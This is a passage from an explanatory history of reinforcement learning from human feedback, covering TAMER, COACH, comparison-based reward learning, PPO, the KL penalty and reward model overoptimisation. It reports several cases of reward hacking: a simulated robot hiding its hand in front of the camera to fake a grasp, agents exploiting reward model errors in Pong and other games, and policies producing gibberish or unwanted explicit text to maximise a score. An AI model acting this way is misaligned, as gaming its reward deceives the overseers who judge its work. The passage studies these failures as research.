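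The trainer also taught the robot two behaviours that combined simpler ones. For the first, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away once near it, then did the same with the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot went back and forth between them. For the second, the trainer used the ball as a lure, a technique from animal training. The robot learned to follow the ball, then followed it to the cylinder, where the trainer pressed +4. This signal used the trace with λ = 0.9999, so it reinforced the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

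COACH learned each of the five behaviours in under two minutes, including the time to check it. TAMER learned the three direct ones but neither of the combinations. It also tended to forget old behaviours as it learned new ones, so the trainer had to repeat earlier feedback.

These results are qualitative and don't include success rates over repeated sessions. The only trainer was a co-author, who deliberately tapered praise and varied its strength, as COACH's model of feedback assumes trainers do. On the robot, the researchers used a variant of the update that changes the policy's preferences for actions directly, so their convergence argument doesn't strictly cover this variant. The study shows that an expert can train a real robot quickly with COACH, but it provides little evidence of how well other people would do.

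### When praise makes TAMER unlearn

MacGlashan and colleagues also found a situation in which TAMER consistently forgot what it had learned. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay with many rapid presses, which added up to a large reward, and then taught it to move forward. When the robot was shown both objects, it correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it moved forward.

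TAMER's update explains why. Suppose that, with both objects in view, the model predicts feedback of 4 for staying and 2 for moving forward. The robot stays, and the trainer gives a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.8, the new prediction for staying is

4 + 0.8 × (1 − 4) = 1.6

This is below 2, so the robot now moves forward. The trainer meant the press as approval, but the algorithm treated it as evidence that staying was worth less than predicted. A trainer who always gave the same amount of praise would not cause this problem, but trainers who judge improvement give less praise as the learner gets better.

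In COACH, positive feedback for staying makes staying more likely, however small the reward. This is a drawback when the trainer keeps praising behaviour the robot has already mastered, because the praise keeps pushing the policy further towards the same action.

### Deep COACH

The policy can then become hard to change. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) saw this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* when they ran the original COACH on images from Minecraft. The policy sometimes favored one action so strongly that no amount of feedback could change it. Their version, Deep COACH, uses a neural network as the policy and adds an entropy bonus, a term in the update that keeps the action probabilities close to even. The agent always takes the most probable action, so when the probabilities are close, a little feedback can change what it does.

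Like Deep TAMER, Deep COACH uses a pre-trained image compressor, so the trainer's signals adjust only two small layers. Both also reuse old feedback. Deep COACH stores sequences of up to ten steps, with each sequence ending in a signal from the trainer, and trains on random samples of them. It weights each stored step by the action's probability under the current policy, divided by its probability when the agent took it. This ratio accounts for changes in the policy but not in the trainer's standards, so reusing feedback has the same weakness as in Deep TAMER.

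Arumugam and colleagues trained agents to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it stopped often on patrol and sometimes forgot its behaviour permanently. Deep COACH had lapses too but usually recovered. The original COACH, working from the same compressed images, learned neither task reliably.

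The trainers gave Deep COACH less feedback as it improved, and in the task with the gold block, most of their early feedback was negative. They relied less on praise than trainers in earlier studies, perhaps because both had helped write the paper and knew how the algorithm worked. They completed only five trials of one task and three of the other, and left tests with ordinary users for later work.

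### Another method called COACH

Celemin and Ruiz del Solar (2019) use the same acronym for a different method, COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans. It is for actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. The person says whether the action should have been larger or smaller, rather than whether it was good.

This COACH, described in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019), uses the advice to learn both a policy and a model that predicts the person's corrections in each situation. The prediction sets the size of the next change to the policy, so that size can vary between situations.

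Unlike a punishment, which only signals that something was wrong, a correction also signals which way to change. But the person must know which direction is better. The actions must also have an order, so "more" or "less" could not guide the virtual dog's choice between going left and going up. The corrective method also has a neural network version, D-COACH, which is easy to confuse with the unrelated Deep COACH.

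## Asking people to compare instead of score

A trainer who gives live feedback has to watch the agent for as long as it learns. Deep TAMER needed only 15 minutes for Bowling, but Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 50 million steps. At about 15 steps a second, the speed at which people saw the games, that is more than 900 hours, or 23 working weeks. COACH was not feasible for such tasks because it learns only while a trainer gives feedback. TAMER learns a reward model, but its designers had used it in much simpler settings, where an agent can find a good policy quickly.

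Christiano and colleagues showed people a tiny part of the agent's behaviour and left the reward model to score the rest. In the Atari experiments, people made 5,500 comparisons per game, which covered at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.5 per cent of the total. In the conference version of the paper, they give a lower figure of about 0.1 per cent for their experiments.

They also asked labellers to watch two short clips and say which was better, because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. Shifting standards, which were a problem for TAMER, should also affect comparisons less. A labeller who has become stricter might give both clips a lower score but would probably still prefer the same one.

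### Acting, comparing and refitting

The system consists of a policy and a reward model, both neural networks, and three processes that run at the same time.

In the first process, the agent acts, the reward model scores each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the predicted reward. The agent has no access to the real score, and the researchers blacked out the part of the screen that displays it. They used policy gradient methods, which work fairly well when the reward keeps changing. The discount factor was 0.99 for the games and 0.995 for the robots, so these agents looked much further ahead than TAMER's.

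The second process picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a labeller. The labeller can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and the program discards the pairs marked "can't tell". Labellers took three to five seconds per answer on average.

The third process refits the reward model to the collected answers by supervised learning. The first process then uses the updated model, which changes the agent's behaviour and gives the second process new kinds of clips to show. The three processes run asynchronously. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips of an untrained agent moving at random. After that, the labellers made fewer comparisons per hour as training went on.

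Most of the labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They had instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. For the Atari games, they first had to play for five minutes. A TAMER trainer has to foresee where a move will lead, but these labellers judged only what they saw. The reinforcement learning algorithm worked out the long-term consequences. The labellers also didn't need to react quickly, so late feedback was not a problem.

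### From choices to rewards

The reward model gives a number to every step, but a labeller's answer concerns a whole clip. Christiano and colleagues connected the two with the **Bradley-Terry model**, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item is preferred. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. Then

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

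If the sums are 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Chess ratings work the same way. The difference between two players' Elo ratings determines the probability that one beats the other, and a difference of 1 in summed reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

The loss for one comparison is

loss = −μ₁ ln P(clip 1 preferred) − μ₂ ln P(clip 2 preferred)

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the labeller chose clip 1, and the reverse if the labeller chose clip 2. For a tie, both are one half.

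People sometimes click the wrong button, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the labeller answers at random. The probability in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71, and the losses change slightly:

| Labeller's answer | Loss with the basic formula | Loss allowing for random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
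| Tie | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Clip 2 | 1.31 | 1.23 |

The allowance matters more when the model is confident. If the sums differ by 10 and the labeller picks the lower-scoring clip, the loss is 10 under the basic formula but only 3 with the allowance, so a single mistake distorts the model much less.

A gradient step raises the predicted rewards in the chosen clip and lowers them in the other. With the basic formula, the strength of this push equals the probability the model had given to the opposite answer. In the example, it is 0.27 if the labeller picks clip 1 and 0.73 if the labeller picks clip 2, so less probable answers change the model more. One comparison cannot show which step made a clip better, but over hundreds of comparisons the model comes to assign higher rewards to events that appear repeatedly in preferred clips.

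Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because both clips are equally long. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the reward, so Christiano and colleagues set the average to zero. The zero point would matter if an agent could end its run early, because the agent might prolong the run to collect positive rewards, like the agents that circled for praise, or end it to avoid negative ones. The researchers had removed such endings from the tasks, but for a different reason. If a run stopped when the robot fell over, the agent would get information about the task that no labeller had provided.

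A few thousand comparisons are little data for a neural network. Christiano and colleagues guarded against overfitting by training three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averaging their predictions. They also drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed people the ones on which the three models disagreed most.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The first tests used tasks that already had a coded reward, so the researchers could hide it from the agent and use it to measure how well the agent did. They compared training from human preferences with training from a simulated labeller, which always preferred the clip with more coded reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the coded reward itself.

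On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. The four-legged Ant did considerably better with human labellers, who were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the agents did slightly better than with the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because the reward model also assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a reward, which makes learning easier.

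The seven Atari games were harder:

| Game | Outcome |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or nearly matched training on the real score |
| Seaquest | Simulated comparisons eventually came near that level, but more slowly |
| Qbert | The same with simulated comparisons, but with human ones the agent never got past the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Simulated comparisons never matched training on the real score, though the agents improved a lot |
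| Enduro | Human comparisons beat training on the real score, while simulated ones did poorly |

In most games, 5,500 human comparisons did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the real score gives it little to learn from, but the labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes the Enduro result as superhuman and says that the method failed altogether on Qbert and Breakout. Short clips of Qbert can be confusing, which may explain the failure there.

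Each result with human labellers comes from a single run, and one of the researchers labelled two of the eight robot tasks because time was short. The results are good evidence that the method can work with ordinary labellers, but small differences between human and simulated feedback may be due to chance.

For tasks without a coded reward, the researchers gave the feedback themselves. The hopping robot learned to backflip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In that time it gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A reward formula that the team spent two hours writing by hand also produced a backflip, but it looked less elegant. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300 comparisons,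 although changes in the background confused it. Christiano and colleagues presented videos of these behaviours but did not measure success rates.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that a day of computing to train an Atari agent cost about $25, and that 5,000 human comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Human feedback had become cheap enough that reducing it further would save little.

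### An endless rally

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated labellers. The most damaging change was collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win them, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably contained many missed balls and hardly any winning shots. A reward model can learn from such clips that missing is bad, but it can learn little about winning. Once the agent can return every ball, it reaches situations on which nobody has given feedback. Leike and colleagues explain that the model's reward estimates are then guesses, and that when a guess is too high, the agent learns to seek out that mistake. If labellers are still comparing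 clips at that stage, they can choose a winning shot over an aimless rally, and the next refit corrects the model.

Other changes gave less clear results. In some tasks, choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed worked worse than choosing pairs at random. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the clips' exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The main advantage claimed for comparisons is that people make them more consistently than they give scores. These tests don't measure that advantage, because the scores came from a program, which is never inconsistent.

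On the robot tasks, comparing single frames taught the model much less per answer than comparing clips. Longer clips taught it more per answer but less per frame. Labellers needed a moment to understand even a short clip, and beyond that their time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which labelling time grew in this way.

### A hand in front of the camera

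Continuing to give feedback does not help if the labeller is mistaken. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object instead. On video this looked like a grasp, so the people judging the clips approved of it.

The Pong agent exploited a reward model that had not learned what people wanted. In the grasping task, the reward model may have predicted people's answers well, but the flat picture had misled the people themselves. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the trick. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Somebody had to notice the problem first, which is harder in tasks where nobody can check the result from another angle.

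Dario Amodei, a co-author of the paper, said in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that the results were limited to very simple environments. The article also raises the possibility that people could give richer feedback by using language or pointing to the part of the screen that shows good behaviour.

### Where the method came from

Preference-based reinforcement learning was six years old by then. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. In one of the papers, Weiwei Cheng and colleagues had a program try the possible actions in a situation, continue each run with its current policy and rank the actions by how the runs turned out. The ranking relied on a known reward and involved no people.

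The other paper was *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), which tested its method on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. The motivation came from swarm robotics, where an expert may know what the whole swarm should do but not what to reward a single robot for. The expert can still watch two attempts and say which is better.

The follow-up, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), has much the same loop as the 2017 method. The agent demonstrates a policy, and the expert ranks it against the best one so far. The agent then updates its estimate of what the expert values and searches for a policy that should do better. It sorts its sensor and motor readings into clusters and scores each run with a weighted sum of the shares of time spent in each cluster. A program played the expert in two simulated tasks, Mountain Car and choosing doses for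 a cancer patient. In these tests, APRIL took about 15 rankings to catch up with an algorithm that had started from an expert's demonstration. Akrour and colleagues already suspected that people might like or dislike a run because of some fragment of it.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli introduced short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Their agent showed an expert two clips, usually ten steps long, that began in the same situation, and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. To find useful questions, it drew two policies that fitted the answers so far and looked for situations in which they would behave differently. The expert was again a program, which judged the clips against a hand-designed policy.

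Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as Akrour and colleagues' work of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of eliciting feedback "closely follows" that of Wilson and colleagues. They mention TAMER and COACH as experiments with real human feedback whose algorithms are "less similar". Their contribution was to make the approach work with neural networks, complex tasks and real people. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, but this took less than ten times as much human time because the clips were short.

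Popular histories often start with TAMER. Hugging Face's list of work that predates the method's use on language models begins with TAMER, followed by COACH and then the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. A history slide in Yang's lecture *Learning from Human Feedback*, which credits the Hugging Face article, lists only TAMER and the 2017 paper. Neither claims that TAMER led to the 2017 paper, but a reader could easily assume it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) cites the 2017 paper and a survey of preference-based methods from the same year as early work, and doesn't mention TAMER in that context.

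TAMER belongs in the history because it trained a reward model on human judgements nine years before Christiano and colleagues did. Researchers in the two lines of work also knew of each other. A poster for *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) lists work by Knox and colleagues alongside its own predecessors. But the procedure later used for language models, in which people compare two outputs and a model learns scores from their choices, descends from preference-based reinforcement learning. The name "RLHF" has obscured this. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, researchers introduced it only later, in papers from 2021 and 2022, and Christiano and colleagues had used the older term.

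### Starting from demonstrations

A learner that starts with random moves can at first give people only clips of random play to compare. In a game such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the first points require a long sequence of correct actions, these early clips all look equally pointless, so people's comparisons carry little information. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits an hour. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues addressed both problems in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) by having an expert play first.

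Their agent began by imitating three to nine recorded games. People, or in most experiments a simulated labeller, then compared clips of its behaviour, making 6,800 comparisons in the full schedule. A reward model learned from these comparisons, and the agent used it to improve by reinforcement learning. In some experiments, the program also paired clips from the demonstrations with clips of the agent's early play and automatically marked the demonstrations as better.

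Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons. Comparisons alone led to no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, but in Enduro they held the agent back because it imitated an expert who played poorly. Ibarz and colleagues call the agent's play in Enduro and Pong superhuman, but their Pong expert set a low standard, losing by eight points on average, while the agent won by about 19.

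Comparisons also don't record how much better one clip is than the other. A labeller gives the same answer whether the two clips are worth 10 and 11 points or 10 and 100. In Seaquest, the reward model failed to learn how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

Human labellers did better than the simulated one only in BeamRider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of their answers, which did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. They also tried to teach something other than the score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. When they favoured clips that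 seemed to show promising exploration, the agent could get stuck repeating the same fruitless movements.

Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from the end of successful runs and trained new agents on them. These models had learned from the full set of comparisons, while the one behind the endless Pong rallies had been trained only on early play. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents still exploited flaws in the reward models, and their predicted reward climbed while their real score collapsed. When people kept comparing clips during training, the predicted reward sometimes rose while the score fell, especially if many labels were wrong, but these drops were temporary.

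## Moving the method to text

In 2019, Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI applied the comparison method, previously used on video clips, to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), they trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books and to write summaries.

The language model is again the policy. For a summary, the prompt is a news article or Reddit post of up to 500 tokens, and the answer has up to 75 tokens. The reward models for Atari games scored every step, but the one for text scores only the finished answer. Training has to use that single score for every token choice, although it doesn't show which choices helped.

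Labellers picked the best of four answers to the same prompt, so they had to read the prompt only once to compare all four. The reward model learned from their choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, extended from two options to four. The model started as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs a score, so it did not have to learn English from a few thousand comparisons.

In an earlier version, labellers had rated answers from 1 to 10. Good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted during training as they got used to the policy's changing output. COACH's designers had found a similar effect with their virtual dog.

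### Small steps with PPO

The policy gradient method in the four-squares example changes the policy once per attempt and then discards the attempt. Generating text takes a lot of computing, so it would help to learn from each answer several times. But the calculation assumes that the current policy wrote the answer, which is no longer true after the first change. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated steps on the same data often cause destructively large changes to the policy. Their algorithm, PPO, allows several passes over the data by removing the incentive to move far from the policy that produced it.

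For a language model, one round works like this:

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch (512 prompts for Ziegler and colleagues' summaries). The program stores the probability of every token the policy chose.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
3. Another network, the value function, estimates the final score from the text so far. If its estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after a token, that token's advantage is about +0.3. The full calculation also counts later changes in the estimate, with less weight the further ahead they come.
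4. The program makes several passes over the batch, four in this case. It raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones.
5. The program discards the batch, and the updated policy writes new answers.

In step 4, the program maximises the average, over all tokens, of

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio) × A)

A is the token's advantage. The ratio is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. The clip function sets any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2.

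Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it:

| Probability now | Ratio | Objective if A = +2 | Objective if A = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 2.4 | −3.0 |

The objective stops rising once a good token's probability reaches 0.12 or a bad token's falls to 0.08, so the policy gains nothing by moving further on one batch. Taking the minimum matters when an update moves a token's probability in the wrong direction. All tokens depend on the same parameters, so a step that helps one token may raise a bad token's probability to 0.15. The objective for the bad token then drops to −3.0 instead of levelling off at −2.4, and later steps push its probability back down.

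Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same algorithm without any limit averaged −0.39, mainly because it scored very badly on one task.

### A penalty for drifting

Clipping limits each round, but two million answers in batches of 512 make about 3,900 rounds, and many small steps can take a policy a long way. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also compared the policy with the language model it started from. They took this idea from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, and trained the policy on the reward

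R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the answer's probability under the policy being trained, and ρ(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has doubled an answer's probability, the penalty lowers its score by β ln 2, or about 0.69β. If training has made the answer less likely, the penalty is negative and raises the score.

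The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the **Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence**, which measures how far the policy has moved. Its unit is the nat, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text the reward model has learned to judge.

The policy with the highest average penalised reward has a simple form:

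π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its starting probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the better one has a starting probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1, while the other has a starting probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0. With β = 1, the better answer's weight becomes 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.272 and the other's stays at 0.9, so the better answer's new probability is 0.272 / 1.172 = 0.23.

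| β | Factor for the better answer, e^(1/β) | Its new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 |

At β = 1, the better answer's penalised reward is 1 − ln(0.232/0.1) = 0.16. The other answer has become less likely, and the bonus for this brings its penalised reward to 0.16 as well. Moving more probability to either answer would therefore gain nothing.

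The formula also shows how a weak penalty can fail. Suppose a nonsensical answer starts with a probability of one in a million, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 8 points above every other answer. At β = 1, its probability rises to only 0.3 per cent. At β = 0.25, the policy produces it almost every time.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy with no penalty, rewarding it for text rated positive by a program trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. Whatever the prompt, the samples they printed began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" On average, the program rated the policy's output 99.97 per cent likely to be positive. Adding a reward for varied output didn't help.

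On another occasion, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would normally produce incoherent text, because it turns the penalty into a reward for drifting away from the starting model. But the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the policy was still penalised for drifting. It kept writing natural English while being trained to produce the text labellers would like least. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt training, as workers can stop the line in a Toyota factory. The penalty had worked as intended, but it only keeps text close to what the starting model might write, which can include harmful text.

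### Good style and copied summaries

In the style tasks, the policy extended a short passage from a book by 24 tokens. Labellers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. They judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Labellers preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to those of the original model 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for description. In 77 per cent of cases, they also preferred its happy continuations to those of a model trained on the Amazon review program. Training on 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement. Ziegler and colleagues thought the tasks might need so little data because language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples.

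For summaries, they collected 60,000 labels for each of two datasets, Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Labellers went on judging new output throughout training. The table gives the share of cases in which they preferred the trained model:

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
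| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row shows a problem with the model, which had learned to copy whole sentences from the source. It did this 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news, though it was selective and usually skipped greetings and other preamble.

One reason is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise false statements but did not mention copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from the model trained on human feedback and found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from the model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. But this does not explain why labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a text to a human-written summary. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers mainly checked for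 copying, which is quick. On Reddit posts, two of the authors picked the same summary out of four 61 per cent of the time. Authors and labellers agreed less often. The paper gives both 38 and 46 per cent for their agreement, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

### Closer work with the labellers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers judge output in large batches, rather than while training ran, and retrained the models between batches. This change left time to check the labels.

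The researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed those who did worst. They paid labellers by the hour, so rushing did not earn them more. Before seeing a post, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

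On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent. The researchers also re-examined the news dataset, where the new labellers still preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. The preference was strong in 20 of 143 comparisons, and in most of these the human-written summary left out a key point or contained information missing from the article. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers may therefore have had good reasons for their choices on news. On Reddit posts, the new labellers rated copied sentences poorly, so carelessness is a more likely explanation for the earlier labellers' choices there.

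Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then trained them with PPO. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the users' own 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better than both, and it also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

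Some of the trained models' advantage came from writing longer summaries than the Reddit users, within the allowed range of 24 to 48 tokens. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted labellers' choices from each summary's source and the ratio of the lengths, then used it to estimate the preference at equal length. This adjustment lowered the preference for the larger model's summaries by about 5 percentage points, to about 65 per cent. Length also accounted for roughly a third of the larger model's lead over a supervised model of the same size.

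Copying was no longer a problem. About 46 per cent of the larger model's word pairs matched the source, slightly fewer than for the supervised model. Better labels were probably only part of the reason, because Ziegler and colleagues' models had also copied much less when they started from supervised fine-tuning.

Training with feedback took more effort than the supervised learning it was compared with. Labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and PPO training for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to spend as much on having people write better summaries to imitate. Their results show that feedback improved on imitating Reddit users, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of a labeller's time than writing them.

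### Too much of a good score

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise policies against a reward model. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties, and asked labellers to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first and then got worse while the reward model predicted further improvement, an effect called **overoptimisation**. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

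The final models had KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats from their starting points. At about 250 nats, the summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of unrelated posts used the same odd phrases and also ended by begging for help, though they still conveyed the rough gist.

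Tests of later reward models suggest where the begging may have come from. In one test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time. About two thirds of the training posts were about relationships, and many of these asked for advice, so good summaries had probably often included a request for help.

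Tracing this curve precisely would take more human judgements than researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured the policies' gold scores.

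They compared PPO with best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

Gao and colleagues fitted a and b separately for each method and reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = a/(2b) = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

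Policies could be optimised further against larger proxy reward models before the gold score began to fall. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

At a given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the KL penalty had the same gold score, so the penalty had only the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. The finding is consistent with the gibberish result, since stopping training early also keeps a policy close to its starting point.

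### Why the true score falls

Random error in the reward model cannot explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer with a proxy score 2 points above average then has an expected gold score 1 point above average. As the proxy score rises, the expected gold score rises half as fast, but it does not fall.

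Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even after extra length stops helping. If they are right, new labels on the policy's current answers should help, as they did in Pong. If b stays the same and the distances add up, splitting the training into k rounds with new labels adds b × d × ln k to the gain. With a = 1, b = 0.2 and d = 10, one round gives a gain of 5.4 and four rounds give 8.2. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula but did not test it.

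Their set-up also cannot show what happens when labellers are mistaken, as with the robot hand in front of the camera, because the gold model is right by definition.

Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also suffer from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that their quality, as judged by GPT-4, follows the same curve as with reinforcement learning. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

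### Asking several reward models

If a policy exploits one reward model's mistakes, other reward models may disagree about the answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data, each with a different random starting point and order of examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. An example with three reward models shows the difference:

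| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1, 1, 7 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

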